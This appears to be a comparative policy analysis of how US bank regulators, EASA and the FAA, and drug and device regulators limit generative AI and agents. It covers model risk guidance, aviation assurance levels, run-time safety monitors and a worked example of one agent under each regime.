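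According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the OCC's spring report found that banks used generative AI and agents mainly to raise productivity and improve customers' experience, with human oversight built into the work. But the OCC added that banks may consider expanding such AI to "material financial decisions". It also listed unsolved problems, including outputs that banks can't explain and validation methods that the industry is still working out.

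Reports that banks use "AI" for lending don't show how much of it is generative AI. Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) describes uses ranging from virtual assistants to regulatory monitoring and credit underwriting. An underwriting system may well be an older machine-learning model that SR 26-2 covers.

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, separates the technologies better, though it is two years old and includes insurers and other financial firms. Foundation models accounted for 17 percent of firms' AI uses. About 55 percent of all uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent were fully autonomous. AI agents have improved greatly since the survey, so the fully autonomous share in particular may now be higher.

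US examiners have been asking their own questions. By June 2026, according to one of Reuters' sources, AI came up in every bank examination. The OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of it in higher-risk work such as lending, checks on customers' identities and sanctions screening. They also asked about:

- vendors, and the subcontractors behind them
- protection of client data
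- guardrails and human oversight
- "kill switches" and plans for what to do if a system fails

The examiners were gathering information and had not yet told banks what to do. By the autumn, they were asking more about agents. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that regulators were asking whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems, whether they used agents in cyber defence, and whether they used Chinese technology.

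Examiners' questions have some effect on banks even though they aren't rules. A bank that can't say which of its departments use a language model in lending, for example, will probably want a better answer before the next visit. But these conversations are private, so one bank can't learn from what examiners told another.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC made some of this public in *Super Intelligence* (2026), which announced a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. The title follows an executive order that adopted "super intelligence" as the federal government's term for AI in general.

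The OCC (2026) explains in the framework that the principles in its April guidance apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so the framework is more relevant to generative and agentic AI. It therefore fills part of the gap, but only for examiners at one of the three agencies. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework sets no requirements or supervisory expectations for banks. Most of the framework's advice describes what a bank "may" do.

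The framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. Examiners may consider how much authority the bank has transferred to the system and how closely people oversee it. The OCC treats technical sophistication as less important. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. By contrast, the draft for drug factories sorts models by type. The FDA's discussion paper, which uses scales for activity and consequence, is much closer to the OCC's approach.

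The OCC also suggests looking at whether an error can be undone. Suppose one agent freezes accounts when it suspects fraud and another sends payments abroad. A wrongly frozen account might cause a customer to miss a rent payment, but the bank can unfreeze it within the hour. Money sent to a thief overseas may never be recovered. The second agent would warrant tighter limits even if it made fewer mistakes.

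The framework describes a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene, as an alternative to a human in the loop. The choice may depend partly on volume. If a system screens 50,000 card payments a day and each approval takes a minute, a bank would need more than 100 people working eight-hour days to approve them all, so it would almost certainly choose monitoring.

The OCC describes monitoring as requiring a practical ability to intervene. If the system releases a payment two seconds after screening it, the person watching the dashboard will usually see a bad payment only after it has left. To intervene in time, the bank needs a control such as holding large payments for ten minutes or stopping the system automatically when the number of unusual payments jumps.

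The framework also covers what a bank might document before deploying an agent, including who may use it, what data and systems it may access, what actions it may take, and when a person must review or suspend it. This record resembles the statement of intended use that drug and device makers write, but adds a list of permissions. The list is valuable because a bank can enforce it in software. For example, an agent without access to the payment system can't send money, whatever text it generates.

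The OCC disclosed that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a person reviewed, edited and approved the result.

State regulators supervise about 79 percent of US banks, many of them small. Pape (2026) reported in September, in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, that the state regulators' umbrella group had published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use.

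### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Regulators in three other financial centres cover generative AI in their general rules or proposals. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) describes international approaches as increasingly divergent.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority set out its expectations in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. Its definition of a model resembles the American one from 2011 but also covers qualitative outputs. A language model that writes credit recommendations can therefore count as a model, although the statement has no separate rules for generative AI or agents. The statement covers more kinds of technology than SR 26-2, but it applies only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital, which leaves out many smaller banks.

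Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine-learning methods, with no exception for generative AI.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) went further in November 2025, when it proposed AI risk guidelines for all financial institutions. The proposed guidelines expressly cover generative AI and AI agents. A firm would keep an inventory of its uses of AI and rate each by its impact, complexity and how much the firm relies on it. MAS proposed a 12-month transition period after it issues the final guidelines.

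| Document | Date | Covers a language model that writes credit recommendations? |
|---|---|---|
| US: SR 26-2 | In effect since April 2026 | No |
| UK: SS1/23 | In effect since May 2024 | Yes, under the general definition, at banks within its scope |
| Canada: E-23 | Takes effect May 2027 | Yes, as an AI method |
| Singapore: MAS guidelines | Proposed November 2025 | Yes, expressly |

None of the three countries bans generative AI from a list of critical tasks. An international bank might have to include a language model in its model risk programme in London and Toronto, but not when it runs the same model in New York. If the bank applied one standard everywhere, which would probably be easier, the British and Canadian rules would shape its American practice too.

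### Restraint or a hole in oversight

Supporters of the agencies' choice point to how fast the technology changes. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, reads the exclusion as a signal that definitive guidance is impractical for now, but insists that banks still have to face the risks. The 2011 guidance lasted 15 years, whereas detailed advice on the language models of early 2025 would already look dated, which partly supports his reading. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, adds that examiners have tools they can use without new rules.

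Critics say the agencies are leaving the hardest problems to the banks. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* makes this complaint, especially about AI agents, and cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because few people used generative AI in 2021 and the lawsuits were not specifically about banks. The concern about agents is better founded, since an agent that can move money can cause a loss before anyone reads its output.

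Some politicians want the federal agencies to reverse course. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have urged Congress to act on the threat. In a related demand, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. This second demand may matter more than the scope of SR 26-2, because adding generative AI to guidance that examiners cannot enforce would change little at a bank that chose to ignore it.

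The case for restraint is persuasive against detailed technical rules, which would age quickly, but much less so against general principles. A clear purpose, tests before use, independent challenge and monitoring don't depend on how a model works, and the UK and Canada apply similar principles without a special regime for generative AI. Less than seven months after leaving generative AI out of the guidance, the OCC treated some model risk principles as instructive for it in its own framework. The agencies could have included generative AI in April with a warning that testing methods were still developing.

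Federal Reserve Vice Chair for Supervision Michelle Bowman also seems to have some doubts. According to Goodwin, she noted that the revised guidance applies narrowly and called for an assessment of whether existing guidance on AI is "fit for the future".

The agencies planned to begin such an assessment with a public request for information. On the day they issued SR 26-2, the OCC (2026) announced that the request would come "in the near future" and would cover model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. In July, CRA still described the request as planned, and it does not appear to have come out by early December. The request would not bind banks, and the agencies would have to read the replies and decide whether to act before drafting new guidance. A joint federal text on generative AI is therefore unlikely before well into 2027.

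## Aviation: levels of AI authority and limits on criticality

Aviation regulators have long set how much evidence a system needs by how much harm its failure could do. For AI, EASA now proposes also considering how much authority the system has to decide and act without a person. Both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) plan to start with systems that can do little harm, because the industry has no agreed way to prove that a trained model is safe enough for the most critical jobs.

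### How harm determines the evidence

Engineers begin with an aircraft's functions, such as braking or showing the pilots their altitude, and work out what would happen if each one failed. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which engineers classify the severity of each failure, examine the design of the aircraft's systems, and then give each system a development assurance level. The level determines how rigorously the manufacturer must develop that system.

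Failures in large passenger aircraft fall into five classes. The mildest has no effect on safety and needs no target. The usual targets for the other four are:

| Worst result of a failure | Assurance level | Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed to show it | Time for 100 aircraft flying 10 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |
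| Major: much more work, possible injuries | C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 months |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 82 years |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | A | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 8,200 years |

The last two columns apply the zero-failure calculation from the vial test, at 95 percent confidence. A manufacturer could show by testing alone that its software meets the target for minor failures, and perhaps for major failures. It could never do so for catastrophic failures, and any change to the software would restart the count.

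Simulation doesn't solve the problem. Ten thousand computers, each simulating flight at 100 times normal speed, could complete three billion hours in about four months. But the simulated flights would contain only situations the programmers had thought of and could model accurately, and rare accidents tend to come from other situations.

For parts that wear out, engineers reach the target through duplication. If each of two independent generators fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. Duplication helps much less with software, because two copies of a program contain the same mistakes and fail together. Aviation engineers therefore normally rely on a controlled development process instead of assigning software a failure rate. For airborne software, that process follows the DO-178C standard.

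Suppose a program must sound a warning if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. The manufacturer writes that down as a requirement, links each line of code to it, and tests the program above and below 500 feet with the gear up and down. If reviewers find a line that isn't linked to any requirement, the manufacturer must justify or remove it. Higher assurance levels require the manufacturer to do more of this work and have independent staff check more of it.

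### Why a trained model does not fit the process

A neural network has no lines of code that engineers can link to requirements in this way. Its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of weights, which are numbers set automatically during training. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that designers can neither derive these weights from the aircraft's requirements nor trace them back to those requirements.

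Test coverage also loses its value as a check on neural networks. Engineers measure how much of a program their tests have run, because a branch that no test has reached may hide an error. But a single test can achieve 100 percent coverage of a neural network, because every input passes through all its neurons to some degree. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for the aerospace companies Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, make this point in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

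The networks that aircraft makers want to install are frozen, so they normally give the same output for the same input. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that these outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) attributes the mismatch to a loss of determinism, which is misleading for these networks. Engineers can know exactly what output a network will give for a particular image, but they can't explain why that output is right, so they have little reason to expect the right output for a slightly different image.

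### EASA's ladder of authority

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists EASA's three main levels for AI systems, each with two sublevels. A newer Level 0 covers software that gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. The table shows how a system at each of the other levels might deal with a thunderstorm ahead.

| Level | Who decides | Who acts | Who can override | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
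| 1A: augmentation | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot can ignore the information | Highlights the storm on the weather display |
| 1B: assistance | Pilot, with the system's advice | Pilot | Pilot can reject the advice | Recommends passing to the north |
| 2A: cooperation | System, within the pilot's directions | System | Pilot | Follows an instruction to pass to the north by choosing and flying the headings |
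| 2B: collaboration | Pilot and system | Pilot and system | Pilot | Replans the route while the pilot talks to air traffic control; either can take over tasks as the storm moves |
| 3A: advanced automation | System | System | A person, perhaps on the ground | Reroutes a cargo aircraft with no pilot aboard; a supervisor can cancel the change |
| 3B: advanced automation | System | System | Nobody | Reroutes the same aircraft with no way for the supervisor to intervene |

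Level 2B is harder to design than 2A because the division of tasks between the pilot and the system can change in flight. At 2A, they can keep to a division that the designers fixed in advance. At 2B, if the system hands fuel monitoring back to the pilot and the pilot doesn't realize it, the fuel goes unmonitored.

A system with little authority can still be dangerous. A collision avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend belongs at Level 1B, since the pilots decide and act. But they may have only seconds to respond, and in cloud they can't see the other aircraft. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues warn in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) that a wrong advisory could send a pilot towards the other aircraft. EASA therefore treats safety impact as a separate criterion from level of authority, much as the FDA's discussion paper grades medical devices by both activity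 and consequence.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers in safety-critical work, and that systems whose workings nobody can follow are unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control or maintenance. The first demand would rule out Level 2 as well as Level 3. It is stricter than current practice, because conventional autopilots already choose and carry out control movements under a pilot's supervision. The second demand is better founded, because engineers can trace an autopilot's behaviour to its requirements but can't yet do this for a neural network.

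### The November 2025 proposal

EASA's proposal, NPA 2025-07, responds to the EU AI Act and would build these levels into detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised machine learning. A supervised model learns from examples that people have labelled, such as images with the runway marked, while an unsupervised model finds patterns in unlabelled data.

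The specifications would not be binding law on their own. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect them to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets out the whole project, lists 14 numbered regulations to amend and three further regulatory frameworks, on subjects from pilot licensing to drones and ground handling.

Comments on the first proposal closed on 10 February 2026. In its September paper for the Asia-Pacific conference, EASA still called it a proposal and mentioned neither a final text nor the second proposal. In the meantime, manufacturers can apply under special conditions, which EASA writes for individual projects using its concept papers on AI.

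### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA uses learning assurance as a substitute for tracing code to requirements. Learning assurance is a set of planned steps for finding and correcting errors in how a model learns. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W.

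Suppose a company wants a camera and a neural network to find the runway during an approach and outline it on the pilot's screen. The company first defines the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system has to work. These might be daylight, at least 5 kilometres of visibility, and paved runways without snow. It also writes requirements for the network, such as placing the outline within 3 metres of the runway's true edges.

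The company then collects images for training, validation during development and the final test, and shows that they cover the whole domain. It also checks the labels and looks for gaps, such as wet runways photographed at only one airport.

The company trains the network on the ground and documents the training well enough to trace each version to the data and settings that produced it. The company then tests the network on independent images. One of EASA's objectives calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on how much worse the network could perform on new images than on its training images.

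The company then transfers the network to the aircraft's computer, which may have less memory than the training computers or round numbers differently. The company must show that the transfer has not degraded the network's performance, test the complete system, and monitor it in service. It must also give pilots enough explanation to use the outline properly. For instance, they might need to know when the network has low confidence because the sun is shining into the camera.

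If the network misses the runway in 10 of 10,000 independent test images, the company can claim with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below about 0.17 percent. That is useful for a display that a pilot can compare with the view outside, but it is far above one in a billion. The company could count a miss only when the network fails on three images in a row, but this would bring the limit down to about 5 in a billion (0.0017³) only if the three failures were independent. They probably are not, because sun glare that hides the runway in one image will probably hide it in the next two.

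This is why EASA's objectives are hard to meet. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that several of EASA's concepts still lack regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use. EASA's MLEAP research project has studied methods for measuring generalisation, data completeness and robustness.

### What the proposal leaves out

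EASA limits how critical an AI system may be, but accounts of the limit differ. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote its earlier position, which was to accept at first only applications whose AI parts are below assurance levels A and B. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary of the new proposal by the drone-rules website 120magl, describes a looser limit that excludes only systems whose failure could be catastrophic.

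The proposal may have changed. 120magl lists assurance levels from AL2 to AL6. In a draft industry standard for aviation AI, AL3 corresponds to level C. If EASA uses the same scale, AL2 would correspond to level B, and some systems whose failure would be hazardous could qualify.

The proposal also keeps safety-related AI from learning in service. EASA told Halldale that learning has to happen offline, with new versions introduced through controlled and documented changes. European drug regulators have drafted a similar ban for critical uses.

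Generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, are left to a later extension of the framework. EASA's March 2024 concept paper classified large language models as hybrid AI, its term for combinations of machine learning with logic or stored knowledge. This is odd, because a language model is itself a neural network that learns from data. The classification matters because the proposal covers data-driven systems and, according to 120magl, excludes hybrid AI with a high safety impact.

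The deferral differs from the draft exclusion for drug factories. EASA intends to write guidance for language models and has not declared them unsuitable for critical uses, but a manufacturer that wanted to install one today would have no specifications to follow. The June 2026 issue of the concept paper does not seem to have changed this. In announcing it, EASA (2026) mentioned reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3, but not generative AI. Comments on that issue closed on 12 August.

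Language models can still help engineers on the ground. The hazard study that describes the safety assessment sequence used one to generate possible accident scenarios from pilots' and controllers' incident reports. Qualified analysts review each scenario and decide whether to enter it in the hazard log. The scenarios don't replace any assessment or count as evidence for certification. The weak point is that analysts who start from the model's list may not look for scenarios it leaves out.

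### The FAA's approach

The FAA's 2024 AI roadmap doesn't define levels of AI authority. The agency objects to describing AI in human terms because this blurs who is responsible. It says AI can perform autopilot functions but can't be a copilot, and that its designer remains accountable for what it does. It also says questions about how pilots use automation should go to human-factors specialists, whether or not the automation contains AI. EASA, by contrast, uses the term "human-AI teaming", which could lead pilots to expect a colleague's common sense from a machine.

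The FAA's main distinction is between static models, which it calls learned AI, and adaptive ones, which it calls learning AI. Engineers can assess each version of a learned system before it flies, but for a learning system they would have to assess the learning process itself. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, though engineers will need new methods to show compliance. It says learning AI may require new regulations.

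The agency wants to gain experience where mistakes matter less, and suggests starting with experimental aircraft and small drones. Level D may be enough even for a small-drone system whose failure could cause loss of control, whereas the same failure in an airliner could kill everyone aboard.

Unlike EASA, the FAA began with individual projects instead of general specifications. It agrees on a method with each applicant and records it in an issue paper. This lets engineers learn from real products, but a company can't easily predict what the FAA will accept, especially if earlier agreements are private.

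The FAA calls its roadmap a living document but does not appear to have released a second version. Weitering (2024) noted in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* that the roadmap does not predict when AI will reach particular milestones. Research has continued, and a US government library released *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on verification methods. The work it covers ended in September 2024.

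### The joint industry standard

European and American authorities both accept DO-178C, so a manufacturer can develop its software once for both markets. Since 2019, SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, have been working on an equivalent for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324.

According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue of the standard will cover only non-adaptive models trained by supervised learning, up to assurance level C. Manufacturers can't use it for a system if the safety assessment gives that system a higher level. EASA's proposal also covers unsupervised learning and perhaps some systems at level B. The standard's first issue leaves out information security and human factors, which separate groups are studying.

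EASA worried that the draft would arrive too late to support the European rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thought the draft focused too much on how a company develops a model and too little on how the finished model performs. The FAA wants measurements of the deployed model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input.

The FAA's request is reasonable for the systems that the first issue will cover. Aviation came to rely on the development process because nobody could test for three billion hours, but a manufacturer can test a level D system for 3,000 hours. Direct measurement becomes less persuasive at levels B and A, where the committee has not yet agreed on guidance.

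The standard is also late. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. By late October, EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December. Three supporting reports, including one on use cases, are due in June 2027. The standard won't be binding when it is published, and manufacturers can rely on it fully only once EASA and the FAA recognise it as a means of compliance.

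### Systems approved or close to approval

The clearest American example is Collins Aerospace's cruise altitude adviser, which uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing power. The pilot decides whether to follow its suggestion, and Collins chose it as a level D trial. The company gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process. The FAA then approved an issue paper on how Collins could show compliance, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. This approval is an agreement about evidence and does not establish that airlines are using the product.

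The adviser is also easier to test than most systems, because the older algorithm can calculate the right altitude for any flight and so give engineers as many correct test answers as they want. A company with a runway camera, by contrast, has to collect and label images.

*EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024) reported that EASA had a framework that would allow Europe's first approval in 2025. *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* (Dubois) named runway-overrun warning systems as a possible first application, followed by traffic detection. But in September 2026 EASA described AI assistance for aircrew as still being explored and mentioned no approved system. The first approval may have been delayed, or EASA may not have mentioned it.

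Forecasts for higher levels also conflict. Weitering reported that EASA anticipated in its roadmap human-AI teaming this decade and fully autonomous airliners around 2050. A training manager at the flight school FTE Jerez told Halldale that EASA expected no approvals for Levels 2 or 3A before 2035. The specifications for Level 2 are still a draft, so manufacturers would be unwise to plan around either forecast.

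### Run-time assurance and its limits

With run-time assurance, engineers may be able to use a complex model without proving that all its outputs are safe. A simple program monitors the model during flight and switches control to an equally simple backup program if the model is about to do something dangerous. Engineers can develop both programs by conventional methods because neither needs machine learning.

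For example, a neural network might choose a drone's route while a monitor predicts its position. If the drone is about to leave its permitted area, the monitor switches control to a backup, which turns the drone around.

Suppose the network gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 flight hours, and the result could be catastrophic. To meet the target of one in a billion flight hours, the monitor and backup together may fail on no more than one in a million of those commands. Most of the proof of safety then has to come from the monitor and backup, which engineers understand, rather than from the network.

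The Military Aviation Authority (2025), Britain's regulator of military flying, accepts that conventionally built safety monitors can limit a system's behaviour and so make its AI less critical. Under EASA's more cautious concept papers, a manufacturer can't claim a lower assurance level for a model merely because it is part of a larger system.

The monitor also has to act early enough. A drone flying at 60 metres per second and banking at 30 degrees turns in a circle with a radius of about 640 metres. If it is heading straight for the boundary and the switch takes two seconds, the monitor must take over roughly 760 metres from the boundary. In a permitted area 2 kilometres wide, the network can then fly freely towards either side only within a central strip less than 500 metres wide. A monitor that intervenes too often also causes problems, particularly with a crew aboard. Christensen and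 colleagues note that the current collision avoidance system often gives false alerts, which add to pilots' workload.

The method depends on a simple rule that separates safe outputs from dangerous ones, such as a boundary on a map. For the runway camera, a monitor could reject an outline in the middle of a lake, but to reject one around a parallel taxiway it would need the runway's location, which is what the network is meant to find. The monitor could compare the outline with a map and the aircraft's satellite position, but an error in that position could make it reject a correct outline. If the network also used that position, the same error could make both wrong.

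The backup also needs a safe action to take. An airliner close to the ground in fog has fewer options than a drone over a field, which can land.

Christensen and colleagues studied a stricter arrangement, called a safety net, for collision avoidance. A new generation of collision avoidance systems looks up its advice in a table. Even one heavily reduced version of the table exceeds 2 gigabytes, but the latest versions of one common flight computer have 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can approximate the table in much less space, but it gets some entries wrong.

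The researchers therefore compared the network with the table at every point and listed the correct answers for the points it got wrong. In flight, the system checks this small list first and uses the network only if the situation is not there. In their best designs, the network reproduced at least 97 percent of the table's entries, and the list corrected the rest. The combined system was nearly 1,000 times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres, and more than 10 times smaller for vertical ones.

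The result matches the original table exactly, but only at the points the researchers checked. Aircraft also fly between those points, so engineers still have to show that the system is safe there. The study used simplified versions of the system, and the full versions have up to 10,000 times as many situations to cover.

A safety net also requires a complete set of correct answers, which does not exist for camera images. Even for grey images of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits, so no list could hold all the images that a runway detector gets wrong.

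## One AI agent under the four sets of rules

The differences between the four regimes are clearest when we apply them to the same system. Suppose a vendor sells three versions of an AI agent built on a language model. The first reads and summarises records. The second also recommends a decision, which takes effect only if a person approves it. The third carries out the decision without a person's approval.

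Four customers each have one task for it:

- A filling room in a European drug factory ran two degrees too warm for 40 minutes, and the factory has to rate this deviation minor, major or critical.
- A US clinic wants to adjust the insulin dose of a patient with type 2 diabetes.
- A US bank is considering cutting a customer's credit card limit from $8,000 to $3,000, because she has started to miss payments on another lender's loan.
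- Mechanics at a European airline have replaced a brake unit, and the aircraft can't fly until someone releases it to service.

Regulators have discussed few of these twelve combinations directly, so many of the answers are inferences from more general texts.

### The agent summarises

Under draft Annex 22, the factory could use the summarising agent for non-critical work, such as preparing a morning meeting, if a qualified person took responsibility for the summaries. Pasting a summary into the deviation record would probably count as critical use. The draft counts a use as critical if it directly affects data integrity, and a summary that left out the 40 minutes would make the record unreliable. The draft doesn't mention summaries, so this is an inference. Until a final text takes effect, the factory has to follow the older rules on computerised systems.

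The FDA's rules may not apply to the clinic's agent. Hall Render lists clinical documentation among the agent tasks that may fall outside device law, though Covington points out that the FDA's discussion paper doesn't settle which functions count as devices. A plain summary of readings the patient typed in probably falls outside device law. A summary that interprets the trace from a continuous glucose monitor is less clearly outside it, because the exemption for decision support doesn't cover software that analyses signals.

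No specific limit applies to the bank. Its regulators' guidance on models, SR 26-2, excludes generative AI, but Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) stresses that the general expectations for risk management still apply to such tools.

For the airline, whether the agent needs qualification depends largely on how the engineer uses its summary. Suppose the agent reads 60 task cards and lists the ones that lack a signature. EASA has said that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. The engineer meets that condition if she checks all 60 cards herself, but then the agent saves her almost no time. If she checks only the cards on the list, she is relying on the agent to have missed nothing, and by EASA's reasoning the tool would need qualification to a level that matches the risk.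 EASA has not applied the principle to this task, but its agenda for an August 2025 research day includes a Lufthansa Group study of a similar tool, a troubleshooting assistant built on a language model (EASA, 2025).

### The agent recommends and a person approves

The draft annex would probably bar the factory from using the recommending agent. A deviation's rating affects how thoroughly staff investigate it, so a rating that is too low could let a contaminated batch reach patients. The quality manager's approval would probably not make the use non-critical, though the company might argue that the model has no direct impact on anyone because the manager makes the decision. The annex covers only critical applications, yet its clause 3.3 concerns models that give input to a person's decision. If a person's approval were enough to make a use non-critical, clause 3.3 would have nothing to apply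 to.

At the clinic, the rules depend on whether a doctor or the patient approves the dose. If the agent recommends 24 units of insulin to a doctor and shows the readings and dosing rule it used, the company could argue that the software is exempt decision support. That argument may well fail, because the FDA has reviewed earlier insulin calculators as devices. If the agent sends the recommendation to the patient, the exemption doesn't apply, and the FDA's paper places advice on basal insulin among the more serious cases.

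Even then, the FDA could authorise the product. Innolitics thinks a bounded, supervised agent could already be authorised, either by comparison with a device on the market or by the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk.

The bank again does not need permission, but lending law still applies. Cutting one customer's credit limit because of her record with another lender generally counts as adverse action, so the bank must be able to give her accurate reasons. That is hard if an officer simply adopts the agent's recommendation.

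A recommendation to release the aircraft would probably be Level 1B on EASA's scale, where the system advises and a person decides and acts. That level doesn't make the tool acceptable. An engineer who relied on the recommendation without checking the work would need a qualified tool, but EASA's proposed specifications don't yet cover generative AI. EASA's 2024 concept paper includes maintenance examples, but they concern planning corrosion inspections and finding damage in images such as X-rays.

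### The agent carries out the decision

If the factory's agent files the rating and closes the case on its own, the draft's exclusion applies even more strongly. The draft may also restrict such agents outside critical uses. In non-critical work, qualified staff must "always be responsible" for ensuring that a language model's outputs are suitable, which the draft equates with a human in the loop. If inspectors read this as requiring someone to check each output, an unattended agent would not be permitted anywhere in the factory, even to schedule training days. On a looser reading, staff would be responsible for the system as a whole and could check samples. The final text may differ, since EMA is still considering responses that favoured allowing generative AI.

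An agent that changes the dose on the patient's insulin pump would be a device. Hall Render gives control of another medical device as an example of what brings an agent under device law. The FDA's grid includes such products at its autonomous end, and in *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects scrutiny of functions that take action to be "calibrated rather than categorical". In 2016 the FDA first approved a pump that adjusts insulin automatically, so automation alone isn't the obstacle, but the company would have no precedent for a generative model that chooses the dose.

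No federal guidance prohibits the bank's agent from cutting the customer's credit limit without human supervision. The OCC's framework for examiners lists credit decisions first among the activities it covers and gives illustrative risk tiers for agents, but it sets no requirements. The bank would still owe the customer accurate reasons for the cut, and examiners could object if its use of agents became unsafe.

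The airline's agent can't release the aircraft. European maintenance rules require authorised certifying staff to issue the release certificate after verifying that mechanics have done the work properly. These rules are binding and much older than EASA's work on AI. If a supervisor could still cancel the release, EASA would probably put the agent at Level 3A, which it began to explore in June. Its guidance for Levels 1 and 2 leaves accountability unchanged, but EASA expects Level 3 to need special consideration because the authority to decide passes to the machine.

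### Whether all four confine generative AI to advice

Broadly, the airline may use generative AI to advise but not to decide. The drug draft is stricter and would not let a language model even advise on a critical matter. The device and bank regulators do not restrict generative AI to advising. For devices, the FDA is considering how to grade generative AI that acts alone, and the US bank agencies set no limit of any kind on such AI in their joint guidance.

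The regimes also differ in what sets the limit, and in how much legal force it has.

| | Drug manufacturing: draft Annex 22 | Medical devices: FDA discussion paper | US banks: SR 26-2 | Aviation: EASA proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for the limit | Type of model, in critical uses | Function: what the device does | Scope: generative AI and agents fall outside | Authority of the system and harm from its failure |
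| Grading of harm | Critical or non-critical | From limited to severe, for one wrong output | By a model's purpose and exposure, but not for generative AI | By severity of failure, through assurance levels |
| Learning in use | Barred from critical uses | Open question; plans agreed in advance may cover some changes | Allowed for models within scope | Kept out of safety-related systems |
| Role of the human | Responsible for outputs in non-critical uses; cannot make a critical use acceptable | Varies from deciding to being absent | Not specified for generative AI | Decides and acts at Level 1; oversees and can override at Level 2 |
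| Force | Draft with no force | Discussion only; device law binds | In effect but not binding; banking and lending law bind | Proposals; existing maintenance and certification rules bind |

Most limits now in force come from law that predates generative AI. A company that reads only the new AI documents could conclude that future guidance will set the limits on the airline's agent, when the maintenance rules already set them.

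The FDA's and OCC's measures of harm also leave out how many people an error affects. The FDA's grid covers the consequence of relying on one wrong output, and the OCC suggests asking whether an error can be undone. By either measure, a mistaken cut to one credit limit is fairly mild, because the bank can restore it the next day. But if a vendor's update makes the agent wrongly cut 1 percent of two million limits overnight, 20,000 customers may have their cards declined the next morning, some at a petrol station or a pharmacy. SR 26-2 includes a suitable measure, exposure, but doesn't apply it to generative AI.

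### Limits by technology

The main disagreement is whether regulators should limit AI based on the technology or how it is used. The drug draft comes closest to limiting it by technology, and the FDA's paper comes closest to limiting it by use.

A limit based on the type of technology is easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether a language model rates the factory's deviations without having to judge a 40-page argument that this particular model, with its filters, is safe enough. Companies have a strong incentive to write such arguments, and an inspector who visits for a few days can't easily test them. The limit is also the same for everyone, so having better lawyers helps a company less.

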